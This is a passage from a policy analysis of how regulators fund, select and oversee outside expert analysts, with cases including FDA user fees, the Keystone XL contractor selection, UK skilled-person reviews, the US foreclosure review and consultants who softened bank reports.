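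The FDA now charges a company more than $4 million to review a drug application with clinical data, and company fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. A company owes the fee when it applies, whether or not the agency approves the drug, and it cannot choose its reviewer or move to a cheaper regulator. FDA reviewers therefore avoid most of the pressure that an analyst paid directly by a firm would face.

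The fees did speed up approvals. The US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the median approval time for standard applications fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.10% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the Act and 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. Only a handful of drugs account for that difference, so it could easily be chance.

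The deadlines may be more of a problem than the fees. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data and found no significant difference in their own analysis. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Reviewers might leave difficult drugs until last, which would explain some of the pattern even if they didn't rush. Either way, a tax-funded regulator with the same deadlines could produce the same result.

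Slow reviews harm patients too. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the Act had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their deliberately extreme estimate of the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew was 56,000 years of life lost. These estimates depend heavily on how much good the drugs did, but they are a reason not to treat every faster approval as a concession to industry.

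The strongest objection is that companies help decide what the FDA promises to do with the fees. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies. The original law also barred the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, and Congress didn't fully lift that restriction until 2007. An agency funded this way could become better at approving drugs without becoming equally good at noticing their dangers.

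If a lapse in the fees would force the agency to lay off reviewers, its managers also have a reason to keep companies reasonably happy. A legislature can limit this influence by setting the fees in permanent law, letting the regulator set its own deadlines, and paying for safety monitoring from the same fees.

### Experts inside the regulator or in a separate body

A government can put its experts inside the regulator or in a separate public expert body. Japan and France both moved theirs into the regulator, for different reasons.

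Before the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan's regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The agency's officials changed posts every few years, as Japanese civil servants commonly do, and a separate public body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, supplied much of the technical knowledge. In 2012 an independent commission set up by parliament concluded that the regulators lacked expertise and that the industry had captured them.

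Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The law also restricted the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, because officials who expect to go back have a reason not to upset future colleagues. In March 2014 the authority absorbed a separate body of technical experts. These reforms gave it more in-house expertise, but hiring remained difficult, and IAEA reviewers in 2016 still urged it to attract competent and experienced staff.

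Japan changed so much at once that the effect of the merger alone cannot be known. Moving the regulator out of the ministry could explain much of any improvement. There was still a strong case for bringing the experts inside, because a regulator whose officials keep changing jobs may not be able to tell when its outside advisers are wrong.

France started from a better position, with a Nuclear Safety Authority that made the decisions and a larger Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety that did research and gave expert opinions. The government proposed merging them in February 2023, as it prepared to build new reactors. The National Assembly rejected the merger that spring, but parliament passed a new bill in 2024, and the combined authority opened on 1 January 2025.

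France's parliamentary office for scientific and technological assessment backed a merger in July 2023. Supporters wanted quicker decisions and less duplication, and thought a single employer could move specialists to urgent work and offer them better careers. These were serious arguments because France had several new reactors to review and a limited supply of nuclear engineers.

Opponents, including many of the institute's staff, feared that experts would lose the freedom to disagree with decision-makers. The institute had published its opinions separately, so outsiders could see when the regulator departed from them. Inside one organisation, a manager can ask for a softer draft before anyone else sees it. Opponents also worried that a long reorganisation would distract or drive away the people needed for the new reactors.

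The French law tries to preserve some of this separation by requiring the new authority to distinguish the staff responsible for an expert opinion from those who prepare the decision, and to publish the results of its expert work. How well this protects the experts probably depends on whether they finish and sign an opinion before managers can ask for changes. The merger is less than two years old, which is too recent to test it fairly on reactors that take a decade to approve and build.

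Japan's experience does not settle the French argument, because Japan brought experts into a regulator that lacked them, whereas France's regulator already had technical staff and a strong institute to consult. A regulator in the French position would gain less from a merger and lose more independent criticism. Where qualified people are so scarce that two bodies would compete for the same few candidates, a single organisation that publishes its experts' opinions seems the better choice.

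### The cost of a staff post and a contractor

Budget officials often object that permanent experts are expensive. *Defense Contracting* (2008), a Government Accountability Office audit, compared the costs of employees and contractors who did the same work preparing and managing contracts at a US Army office. In August 2007, contractors made up 42% of the office's contract specialists. The Army was paying up to 27% more for a contractor than for an employee at a similar grade, based on the contractors' full hourly rates and the employees' salaries, benefits and overheads.

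This comparison covers administrative specialists at one office, and the result may differ for scarce engineers. A later audit, *Civilian and Contractor Workforces* (2018), reviewed a wider Defense Department comparison, in which the cheaper group varied with the job, location and skill level.

The Army figure still gives a useful rule of thumb. Suppose an in-house engineer costs $200,000 a year and a contractor costs 27% more for the same hours. The contractor would cost $254,000 for a full year but $127,000 for six months. Hiring the in-house engineer becomes cheaper once the regulator has about nine and a half months of work a year. A regulator that reviews battery designs all year should therefore hire a battery engineer.

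The calculation omits the time staff spend choosing and supervising the contractor and the knowledge lost when the contract ends, both of which favour the permanent post. But a regulator may struggle to dismiss an employee whose speciality has become obsolete, which matters more in software than in bridge building.

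## Choosing and paying outside analysts

A regulator that hires an outside analyst must decide who lists the candidates, who chooses among them, who pays, who the analyst's legal client is, and what other work the analyst must turn down. The firm under review often has a say in several of these decisions. It may suggest candidates because it knows the field, or pay because taxpayers would object to paying.

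### Who draws up the list

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. An agency short of staff can choose and supervise a contractor to help write the study while the applicant pays. The State Department did this for Keystone XL, a pipeline that the Canadian company TransCanada wanted to build from Alberta into the United States.

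For TransCanada's 2008 application for a Keystone XL pipeline permit, the State Department chose Cardno Entrix as its contractor. According to the Office of Inspector General's *Special Review of the Keystone XL Pipeline Permit Process* (2012), the process let TransCanada decide which contractors could bid, read all the proposals, and send the department a ranked list of three. The inspector general found no improper influence and called TransCanada's role minimal, because the department controlled the wording of the request for proposals, knew the contractors, and made its own choice. But TransCanada could have kept a strict contractor off the list without breaking any rule.

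The department was also a poorly informed buyer. It did not verify Cardno Entrix's statement that the firm had no conflict of interest. A press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *State Department IG Finds Flaws in Pipeline Review*, quotes the inspector general's finding that the officials in charge had "little or no" experience with environmental law.

TransCanada applied again in May 2012. That month, the department adopted a new selection process and hired a coordinator with 30 years of relevant experience. She collected lists of contractors from five federal agencies and TransCanada, and invited the ten that appeared on more than one list. TransCanada could no longer add a contractor by itself, but a contractor named by only one agency would be invited if TransCanada had listed it too.

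The better list still drew little competition. The ten contractors had 14 days to respond. Three did, and only Environmental Resources Management (ERM) passed the department's screening. A regulator that needs rare skills should probably look for candidates before an application arrives and give them longer to bid.

### Who picks when the firm pays

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can make a bank or insurer undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. Under section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the regulator can appoint the expert itself or require the firm to appoint someone the regulator has nominated or approved.

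Firms appoint most of the experts who review them. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* counts 31 reviews. The firm appointed the expert in 26 of them and the FCA in five. The PRA commissioned another 14, all under contracts between the firm and the expert. The firm usually proposes the expert it prefers and the FCA decides whether to approve, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*.

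Approving an analyst the firm proposes is a much weaker safeguard than choosing the analyst. A firm that knows which competent analysts tend to be lenient can propose one of them every time, and each would pass a check of skills and independence. The FCA's *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons* allows the regulator to avoid this by nominating the expert or giving the firm a shortlist. The FCA may also appoint the expert directly when a matter is urgent or sensitive, or when one review covers several firms.

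The expert also has a reason to be strict, because the FCA may not approve a consultancy again after a soft report. Eleven consultancies carried out all 31 reviews between them, so each probably cares what the FCA thinks of it. But they also want work from banks. In *Skilled Persons (s166) Reviews*, Forvis Mazars offers both to carry out these reviews and to help firms through reviews by others. The FCA could learn which pressure is stronger by appointing the expert itself in a random sample of routine cases and comparing the findings with those from other routine cases.

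### The cost of letting the firm pay

The 19 reviews that the FCA completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of about £2.5 million each. Three reviews of insurance businesses cost about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). Those three therefore averaged about £208,000 each, and the other 16 about £2.9 million.

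The firm under review pays for a section 166 expert, whether the firm or the FCA makes the appointment. If the FCA instead uses its own staff or hires investigators under its other powers, the money comes from the general fees that all firms pay. A section 166 review therefore costs the FCA little beyond the expense of supervising it, while another in-house expert would add a salary every year. Under its rules, the FCA has to consider the cost to the firm, but the arrangement still makes it tempting to commission outside experts for knowledge that the FCA's own staff ought to have.

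At £150,000 a year per specialist, £47.6 million would pay for about 317 years of staff time. Much of the work was too specialised or irregular for permanent posts, and some reviews spanned more than one year. Still, a regulator that keeps commissioning the same kind of review should compare the firms' bills with the cost of a permanent team.

### Whose client the analyst is

An analyst normally owes confidentiality to the client who signs the contract. If that client is the firm under review, an analyst who notices a problem outside the agreed scope could breach the contract by telling the regulator.

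The FCA deals with this by setting some of the contract's terms. The firm must waive confidentiality, and the contract must require the expert to cooperate with the FCA and allow the expert to report serious rule breaches. The FCA can enforce these terms in court, and nobody can change them without its consent. The firm must also give the expert access to its records. Boeing's representatives had no comparable duty to tell the Federal Aviation Administration about some of the safety problems they found.

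On the Keystone XL pipeline, ERM worked for the State Department, but its contract was with the applicant, TransCanada. ERM could discuss billing with TransCanada but needed the department's permission to discuss anything else. The two companies negotiated the payment terms before the department approved the contract. Such negotiation is a weak point in any arrangement of this kind, because the applicant can bargain down the hours until the analyst has no time for awkward questions. The regulator can prevent this by setting the hours and rates before the applicant sees the contract.

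### Which other business to bar

ERM had to complete a conflict-of-interest questionnaire that asked whether, in the past three years, it had had any direct or indirect relationship with a business that the work could affect. ERM answered no and added that it had no existing contract or working relationship with TransCanada, which is a much narrower claim.

Campaign groups found public documents showing that ERM had worked for more than a dozen of the largest companies in Canada's oil sands, which stood to gain from the pipeline. ERM's deputy project manager had worked on TransCanada projects between 2005 and 2011, before joining ERM, but the department removed this history from the résumé it published. An ERM affiliate had also worked on an Alaskan pipeline in which TransCanada was a partner. ERM first told the department that this work had ended by October 2011, but later corrected the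 date to June 2012, the month ERM submitted its Keystone proposal.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Keystone XL Pipeline Project Compliance Follow-up Review* (2014) found that the department's check for conflicts of interest was effective and its conclusions were reasonable. ERM had disclosed its energy clients elsewhere in its proposal, and the department's lawyers had asked follow-up questions and searched for links to TransCanada. But they had not written down their analysis, so the inspector general had to reconstruct much of it from interviews.

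Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who opposed the pipeline, objected in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2014) that the review had examined only whether the department followed its own flawed process. He had a point, because the legal test for a conflict of interest was narrow. Under federal guidance from 1983, a conflict was unlikely unless the contractor had a stake in the project, an incentive clause or a guarantee of future work on it. One court held that merely expecting construction work on a project was not enough to invalidate a study. Yet the hope of future work might lead an analyst to hold back a bad finding. The test is therefore too lenient for choosing whom to hire, though it may suit courts deciding whether to throw out a finished study.

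Another common test is the size of the financial relationship. Friends of the Earth's *Investigation reveals flaws in State Departments Keystone XL review process* quotes the 2012 review as saying that officials at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ignored relationships worth less than 1% of a contractor's annual revenue. Under that rule, a company with revenue of $1 billion could receive almost $10 million a year from the applicant. That sum might be trivial to the company but pay for the whole office that writes the study, so the regulator should compare it with that office's income.

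If a regulator barred everyone who has worked in the industry, it would struggle to find analysts who understand pipelines. It can instead bar its analysts from taking new industry work during a review. The State Department asked ERM to turn down some jobs on other pipelines while the review continued, although the law did not require this.

A bar on side work for the firm can also continue after the report. If the analyst in the earlier example who might earn $50,000 a year from such work were barred from it for the first three years, honesty would start to pay at a detection chance of about 3% instead of 6%. The analyst will want a higher fee in return, and the regulator can weigh that against the cost of more back-checks.

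### Letting applicants write their own reviews

In 2023 Congress gave applicants a larger role by authorising them to prepare their own environmental impact statements, as ICF's *What project sponsors need to know about NEPA implementation* explains. The agency must still evaluate an applicant's statement independently and take responsibility for it. ICF is a consultancy that sells this kind of work and was one of the two unsuccessful bidders for the 2012 Keystone contract.

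The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) then withdrew its government-wide rules on these reviews, which had included disclosure requirements for contractors. The withdrawal came in April 2025, followed by a final rule in January 2026, according to an Agriculture Department notice in the Federal Register (2026). Agencies now set their own procedures. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that the Defense, Energy and Interior departments moved most of theirs from binding rules into guidance in July 2025. Interior kept a few provisions as rules, including those on documents prepared by applicants and contractors, and made them final in February (Federal Register, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency's revision was still a proposal in June, according to ESA's *Permitting Policy Tracker*.

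Applicants can now also pay for a faster environmental review. Arnold & Porter's *Big Changes to NEPA This July* (2025) describes a fee of 125% of the estimated cost of preparing the document. In return, the agency must finish a full impact statement within one year instead of two, and a shorter assessment within 180 days instead of a year. The CEQ's *Section 112 NEPA Project Sponsor Opt-In Fees* confirms that applicants can use this option even when they prepare the document themselves.

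There is a reasonable case for these changes, since applicants know their projects and long reviews delay clean power lines as well as oil pipelines. But an applicant that writes its own study also chooses and pays the consultants who do the work, so agency staff must be able to spot a bad study. They now have less time to do so, and ICF reports that the federal workforce has shrunk. Spending the new fees on specialists would help. Otherwise, the deadline will make errors harder to catch while the conflicts of interest get worse.

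### When the regulator overrules good advice

Georgia's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, had a better arrangement for supervising two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant. After approving the project in 2009, it chose an independent construction monitor, the nuclear engineer William Jacobs, and had Georgia Power, the main owner, pay for him. Jacobs and the commission's staff testified in regular public hearings on the cost and schedule. Georgia Power could not dismiss him or keep his testimony private.

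In March 2017, Westinghouse, the reactors' designer and main contractor, filed for bankruptcy. Georgia Power wanted to continue, and forecast that the reactors would start in November 2021 and November 2022. Commission staff and their consultants testified that finishing the project was no longer economic for customers. That December, the five commissioners voted unanimously to let it continue, but reduced the profit Georgia Power could earn on it. In 2020, the monitoring team warned that the company was highly unlikely to meet its dates. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about 20 and 17 months later than the 2017 forecast. The total cost passed $30 billion, more than double the original estimate.

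The commissioners were entitled to disagree. They were also considering carbon emissions, the variety of Georgia's power supply and jobs, which a construction monitor cannot weigh for them. But the case shows that an independent analyst can be largely right about the schedule without changing the decision.

Years of public testimony warning of delays probably strengthened the staff's position later, when they negotiated a settlement with Georgia Power. The settlement, which the commission approved in December 2023, let the company charge customers for about $7.6 billion of its construction costs and left it to absorb about $2.6 billion. A regulator can make such warnings harder to ignore by requiring decision-makers to answer them in writing before they vote.

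### Levies and pooled funds

Firms can also pay for analysts through a shared fund. All the firms in a sector pay a levy into the fund, and the regulator uses it to pay analysts at rates the regulator has set. This prevents a firm from haggling over the fee for its own review or withholding payment after a bad one.

If 20 firms share the cost of ten reviews a year at £500,000 each, an equal levy is £250,000 per firm. That could ruin a small firm, so most levies depend on size. If the levy is proportional to revenue, a firm with 40% of the sector's revenue would pay £2 million of the £5 million total and would have a strong reason to persuade the government to shrink the fund. A pool therefore protects analysts better in a sector with hundreds of firms than in one with a handful, such as frontier AI. It helps to set the levy in law for several years at a time and to keep firms out of negotiations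 over what the fund will buy. Drug companies that pay user fees gain influence through such negotiations.

Pools also remove a useful incentive to keep good records. Under section 166, a bank with chaotic records pays for the extra hours they cause, while a flat levy makes its better-organized competitors share that cost. A regulator could pay for the standard review from the pool and charge the firm for extra hours at a fixed rate, as long as the regulator decides how many hours the analyst needs.

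### Assigning analysts at random

Random assignment takes the choice of analyst away from the firm but, unlike a pool, does not change how the analyst is paid. India's environment ministry adopted it nationally in the Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025. State pollution boards had too few staff to inspect all the plants they oversee. The rules create a profession of private auditors, who qualify by exam or experience and then register with an agency the ministry designates. The system assigns registered auditors to plants at random. The boards keep their power to inspect.

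The Gujarat experiment is encouraging evidence for assigning auditors at random, but it tested random assignment only in combination with other changes. A state that adopts random assignment alone should therefore not expect the same fall in false reports. If the plant still pays auditors directly, a manager can influence them by delaying payment or offering other work.

Critics also worry that states will treat private auditors as a substitute for hiring inspectors. Another risk is that an auditor who knows textile mills may miss problems at a chemical works. The regulator can reduce this risk by drawing only from auditors qualified for that kind of plant, but it then needs enough of them to keep the draw unpredictable. The rules are little more than a year old, so it is too soon to know how these problems will develop.

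The United States considered a similar system for credit ratings after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken covering securities backed by mortgages and other loans. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with investors in the majority, would have assigned a rating agency to give each security its first rating. The board could have chosen agencies by lottery or by a formula that took past accuracy into account. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice.

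Opponents raised several objections:

- **Quality.** A lottery gives careless agencies as much work as careful ones, so nobody gains customers by improving.
- **Competition.** Guaranteed work could keep weak agencies alive, and a board that also controls fees could stop a better agency from charging more or a cheaper one from charging less.
- **False reassurance.** Investors might treat a rating as having the government's approval and do less checking of their own.

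The objection about quality is serious, but it assumes that agencies now compete to be accurate. Issuers chose the agency for the securities Franken had in mind, and they had reason to prefer a generous one. A formula that rewards accuracy would answer the objection better than a pure lottery, although accuracy is hard to measure when defaults are rare. If each of a good agency's deals has a 2% chance of default, it can expect four defaults in 200 deals, but it would have six or more by chance about one time in five. The board might therefore need many years of results to tell good agencies from mediocre ones.

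Weak agencies seem easier to deal with, since the board could set an entry standard and drop any that fall below it. False reassurance is harder to prevent, and it is also a risk whenever a government chooses the expert.

Congress left the assignment system out of the final Dodd-Frank Act and told the SEC to study it. SEC staff published the study in December 2012. The SEC held a public discussion in May 2013 but never set up the system. The proposal therefore provides no evidence about how assigned ratings would perform.

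### Conflicts among analysts the regulator pays

Even when a regulator pays the analyst, the analyst may still have an interest in the answer. In 1992 and 1999, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired Science Applications International Corporation, a large government contractor, to help with possible rules on when industry could safely recycle or reuse slightly radioactive metal and other materials from nuclear sites.

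SAIC certified that it had no conflict of interest and promised to report any that arose. It did not tell the NRC that it was working with the nuclear company BNFL on a project to recycle metal from a government site in Tennessee, or that it had ties to a trade association that promoted recycling. A lenient rule might have made that business more valuable. The NRC learned of the BNFL project in late 1999, though not from SAIC's certificates, and stopped the work.

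The government sued SAIC for fraud and breach of contract. In 2008 a jury found for the government on both, and the court awarded about $6.5 million, nearly all of it for fraud. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the breach of contract finding but threw out the fraud verdict, because the jury could have found that SAIC knowingly made false claims by combining facts that different employees knew separately. In a large company, one person may sign the certificate while another runs the conflicting project, and neither may know what the other does. A regulator should therefore require a named executive to certify that the company has searched its client and accounting records for conflicts and knows of none.

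Checking SAIC's dealings with the firm under review would not have revealed the problem either, because the NRC was writing a general rule and wasn't reviewing any one firm. The relevant question was who would gain from each possible rule.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with the management consultancy McKinsey. From 2008 it paid McKinsey more than $140 million, partly for advice on organising its drug-review centre. Over much of the same period, McKinsey advised Purdue Pharma and other makers of opioid painkillers, including on how to deal with the FDA. McKinsey did not disclose this work to the agency.

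The conflict became public largely through legal disputes over opioids, which revealed McKinsey's work for Purdue. In October 2021 the news organisation ProPublica reported that McKinsey had never told the FDA about its opioid clients. The House Oversight Committee reported in April 2022 that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers, some of them at the same time. It also found that consultants had mentioned their connections at the FDA when seeking business from drug companies.

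McKinsey replied that it had advised the FDA on administration, not on particular drugs. Its advice is therefore less likely to have changed any one approval, and the committee did not show that it had. But an adviser who helps design a regulator's procedures learns how the regulator works, and a company trying to influence the regulator would pay for that knowledge. The same people should not advise both the regulator and such a company, even on different subjects.

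In December 2022 Congress ordered an update of the federal rules on contractors' conflicts of interest, including conflicts arising from work for private clients. Two years later, McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal investigations into its work for Purdue. The settlement also covered an allegation by the government that McKinsey had failed to disclose its conflicts to the FDA.

### A screening checklist

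A regulator can put these questions to any candidate before signing a contract, and repeat them whenever the work changes.

| Question | Case behind it | What the regulator should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the firm add, rank or remove candidates? | TransCanada decided who could bid in 2008 | Build the list from several independent sources and record the firm's suggestions |
| Have the analyst, its affiliates or the named staff worked for the firm in the past three years? | ERM's affiliate finished related work in the month ERM applied | Ask for payment records with dates, and replace staff who would be judging a recent client |
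| Who else would gain from each possible decision, and does the analyst work for them? | SAIC's recycling project; ERM's clients in the oil sands | List the interests first, then compare them with the analyst's clients and investments |
| How much does the office doing the work depend on those clients? | The 1% test measured the whole company | Measure the income of the office or team |
| Will the same people advise the regulator and the industry? | McKinsey staff worked for the FDA and opioid makers | Approve staff by name and bar them from related industry work |
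| Can the analyst take work from the firm afterwards? | The legal test on Keystone XL overlooked hopes of future work | Write a bar of two or three years into the contract |
| Who signed the declaration, and what did they search? | SAIC's knowledge was spread among its employees | Require a named executive to describe the search, with repayment of the fee if the declaration is false |
| Has anyone at the regulator checked it? | Nobody verified Cardno Entrix's statement | Verify it independently and keep written reasons |
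| Who sets the hours, and who may end the contract? | TransCanada and ERM negotiated payment terms | Fix both before the firm becomes involved |

Disclosing a tie to the firm need not rule a candidate out. For example, the regulator may be able to accept past work for the firm if the people who did it have left. But it should normally reject a candidate that makes a false or evasive declaration, because it will depend on the same people to report what they find.

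In a small field, every qualified candidate may have a conflict of interest. The regulator can then hire two analysts whose other clients want opposite outcomes, and ask each to identify the weakest assumption in the other's work. This helps only if the regulator's own staff can judge the dispute. If they can't, borrowing specialists from a public expert body or a foreign regulator is safer than choosing the least conflicted consultant.

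## Controlling the report and checking the work

Even a capable analyst with no ties to the firm can produce a useless report if the regulator doesn't say clearly what to look for, the firm talks the analyst out of a finding, or nobody checks the work until it is too late to repeat it. American bank regulators had all of these problems with consultants hired by banks.

### The Independent Foreclosure Review

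Mortgage servicers collect homeowners' payments and start the process of taking the home (foreclosure) when the payments stop. In September 2010, staff at several American servicers were accused of signing foreclosure documents without checking them. Bank regulators, chiefly the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve, inspected the large servicers. In April 2011 the regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire consultants, and the Federal Reserve later ordered two more to do so. The consultants had to search the servicers' files from 2009 and 2010, find borrowers who had lost money because of errors, and recommend compensation.

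GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013), an audit for Congress, explains that each servicer proposed a consultant, and the regulators checked the consultant's independence and approved the contract. For the original 14 servicers, seven consulting and accounting firms supplied 14 teams, and more than ten law firms advised them. Any of the roughly 4.3 million eligible borrowers could ask for a review, and the consultants also sampled files from categories likely to contain errors. By December 2012 they had more than 800,000 loans to review. One file could run to more than 2,000 pages and take up to 50 hours.

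By August 2012 the consultants had cost the servicers $1.7 billion, as GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports. American Banker's *Foreclosure Reviews Exorbitant for Banks, Gold Mines for Consultants* cites bankruptcy filings by one servicer, ResCap, which expected to pay the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) $12,500 for each of 20,000 files, or $250 million. ResCap expected to pay harmed homeowners only $35 million to $60 million. PwC's staff charged $235 to $630 an hour, so $12,500 would buy 20 to 53 hours. PwC also earned $425 million from reviews for three other servicers, according to figures in American Banker's *Democrats Chide Regulators Over Failed Independent Foreclosure Review*.

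The regulators began to shut the review down in January 2013. Consultants for the servicers that settled that month had finished about 14% of the files they were due to review. Eventually, 15 of the 16 servicers agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and to provide $6 billion of other help, such as easier loan terms. The cash payments ranged from $300 to $125,000 and averaged just under $900 per borrower. For nearly all borrowers, the amount depended on broad facts about the loan, and nobody established whether the servicer had made a mistake. The remaining servicer, OneWest, continued its review.

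### Why nobody could compare the results

The regulators told the consultants how precise their samples should be but not what error rate to expect. Eight of the 14 teams assumed an error rate of zero, three assumed 3%, and three assumed 10%. As a result, some sampled about 100 files in a category and others about 370. GAO also found that one consultant would look further into a category after a single error, while another would do so only after five.

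These choices could matter a lot to borrowers. Suppose 1% of the files in a category contain errors. A team that samples 100 files and looks further after finding one error would look further about 63% of the time. A team that samples 370 files and looks further only after finding five errors would do so about 31% of the time. Two borrowers with the same complaint could have different chances of compensation, depending on whom their servicer had hired.

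The teams also wrote their own test questions, about 2,600 for one team and 16,000 for another. Their law firms interpreted state foreclosure laws differently, and the teams disagreed about what to do when a document was missing. Regulators issued 29 pieces of joint guidance between May 2011 and October 2012, and consultants said they had to retrain reviewers and redo files when the guidance changed.

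Regulators held weekly calls and visited the consultants, but the weekly reports gave the number of files without the types of error, and nobody compared the test questions across teams. The regulators planned to look for inconsistencies after the teams had finished, when fixing them might have meant reviewing the files again. They also had no objective way to tell when a team had found enough of the harmed borrowers. GAO suggested randomly sampling each servicer's whole population to estimate how many borrowers had been harmed, so that regulators could compare the estimate with the number found.

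Among the completed files, the share showing financial harm ranged from zero at two servicers to 23.9% at another. The teams started with different kinds of files. Some servicers may also have made more mistakes, and some teams may have been lenient. Nobody independently reread the files, so the review provides little evidence on whether payment by the servicers biased the findings.

The regulators could have tested these explanations by giving all 14 teams the same 50 files at the start. At ResCap's price of $12,500 per file, this would have cost $8.75 million, or about 0.5% of what the servicers had spent by August 2012. The teams would have needed extra time to understand another servicer's records, and the price might have been several times higher, but the regulators would have seen the differences while there was still time to agree on a method.

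### The regulators' defence

In *Testimony of Daniel P. Stipano* (2013), the OCC's deputy chief counsel defended the general practice of making banks hire consultants. The OCC had required them in about 190 of 600 formal enforcement actions between 2008 and 2012, mostly at small banks without their own experts. Over ten years, consultants' rechecks of bank transactions for money laundering had led to new or amended reports covering about $23 billion of suspicious activity. This is good evidence that consultants find problems, but it doesn't show how much they missed.

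Stipano conceded that the foreclosure review had failed in its main aim of compensating people promptly. He blamed its unprecedented scale and the OCC's failure to plan properly at the outset.

Stopping the review was easier to defend than the way it had been run. Consultants projected at least $2 billion more in fees, and the OCC thought the work would take another one to two years. It estimated that borrowers would receive about $1.2 billion if the harm rate stayed at the 6.5% found so far. Naked Capitalism's *Foreclosure Review Hearings Show It's Time to Burn Down the OCC* (2013) transcribes an exchange in which Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how regulators could set a figure without knowing how many people the banks had harmed. Richard Ashton of the Federal Reserve answered that any alternative would have meant delay.

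GAO later tested the settlement against other assumptions. Even if every servicer had matched the worst harm rate, compensation would have been about $3.7 billion, slightly less than the $3.9 billion the servicers paid in cash. Borrowers as a group therefore probably did not lose money because of the settlement. But some of the money went to people who had not been harmed by any error, and a person with a serious, provable loss might have received more under a full review.

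Regulators also struggled to discipline a consultant for poor work. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Outsourcing Accountability* (2013), Senator Sherrod Brown said that one of the seven firms had received more than one formal notice to improve and still had not done so by the time of the settlement. The OCC refused to name the firm because it treats such information as confidential. That protected the firm from damage to its reputation, which might have given it a reason to improve.

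The OCC could punish a contractor directly only if it proved knowing or reckless misconduct that was likely to harm the bank. A careless review that deprived homeowners of compensation might not harm the bank. Stipano asked Congress to make enforcement easier. A regulator without such a law can still require the contract to include terms for repaying fees and publishing performance notices.

### What two banks had consultants change

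In 2007 and 2008, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ investigated whether it had handled dollar payments for countries under American sanctions, and hired PwC to review past transactions. PwC learned that the bank's manual for foreign transfers told staff to leave out details that would link a payment to a sanctioned country. This undermined the whole review, because a search for "Iran" would miss any payment from which staff had removed the word.

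According to Posner (2014), PwC's draft originally stated that PwC would have used a different approach if it had known about the instruction, and would have recommended a forensic review of the bank's transfers. At the bank's request, PwC removed this statement and deleted or weakened others. It also added wording, largely dictated by the bank's lawyers, saying that the instruction would not have affected the completeness of the data.

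New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks in the state, settled with PwC in August 2014. PwC paid $25 million and, as Business Insurance's *PwC settles with New York regulator* reports, agreed that for 24 months it would take no new work requiring the department's approval or access to confidential bank information. PwC responded that the case involved a single engagement completed more than six years earlier and that its report had disclosed the relevant facts. But the regulator also needed PwC's opinion of what the instruction meant for the search, and the opinion in the final version was the opposite of the one PwC had first written.

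The bank paid another $315 million that November, which brought its total penalties to $565 million, according to DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014). In a statement, BTMU said the agreement resolved issues about its instructions to PwC and its disclosures to the department. It promised to take action on the people involved.

The case against Promontory Financial Group, another consultancy, was more disputed. Promontory reviewed Standard Chartered's transactions with sanctioned countries from about 2009 to 2011 and gave New York's regulator many reports and presentations. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) accused it of softening their language and removing terms that might have alarmed regulators. Export Law Blog, which thinks the department overreached, notes that Promontory changed some of the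 wording at the request of the bank's outside lawyers.

The department controlled access to confidential information that consultants need to work for banks, which gave it power over Promontory even though it had no licence to revoke. Shearman & Sterling's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Report on Investigation* (2015) explains that the department announced it would deny Promontory's pending and future requests for access. Promontory disputed the findings and complained of "regulatory overreach", according to Zagaris (2016). The two sides settled fifteen days later. Fox Business' *NY state bank regulator, consultant Promontory reach settlement agreement* (2015) reports that Promontory agreed to pay $15 million and to take on no new work requiring such access for six months.

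Clients often have good reasons to comment on a draft, and softer wording is sometimes more accurate. A regulator can judge a change by asking whether the original passage would have led it to act. PwC's original passage could well have led to a forensic review of the bank's transfers, so removing it was serious. A change of tone is harder to judge unless the regulator can read both versions.

The bans may have hurt the firms more than the payments did. PwC's $25 million payment was about 6% of what it earned from just three foreclosure reviews, while a two-year ban put its work for many other banks at risk. But a ban deprives the regulator of a qualified firm, which is a problem when there are only a few.

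### Rules for drafts, contact and working papers

New York had already settled a similar case in June 2013. Deloitte's financial advisory unit paid $10 million and gave up new business with New York-regulated banks for a year, over accusations that it had watered down a report on money-laundering controls at Standard Chartered. The settlement also set out procedures that the department wanted other consultants to follow:

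- The consultant gives the department a work plan and reports any changes to it.
- The final report lists the people outside the consultancy, including the bank's lawyers, who commented on the substance of drafts.
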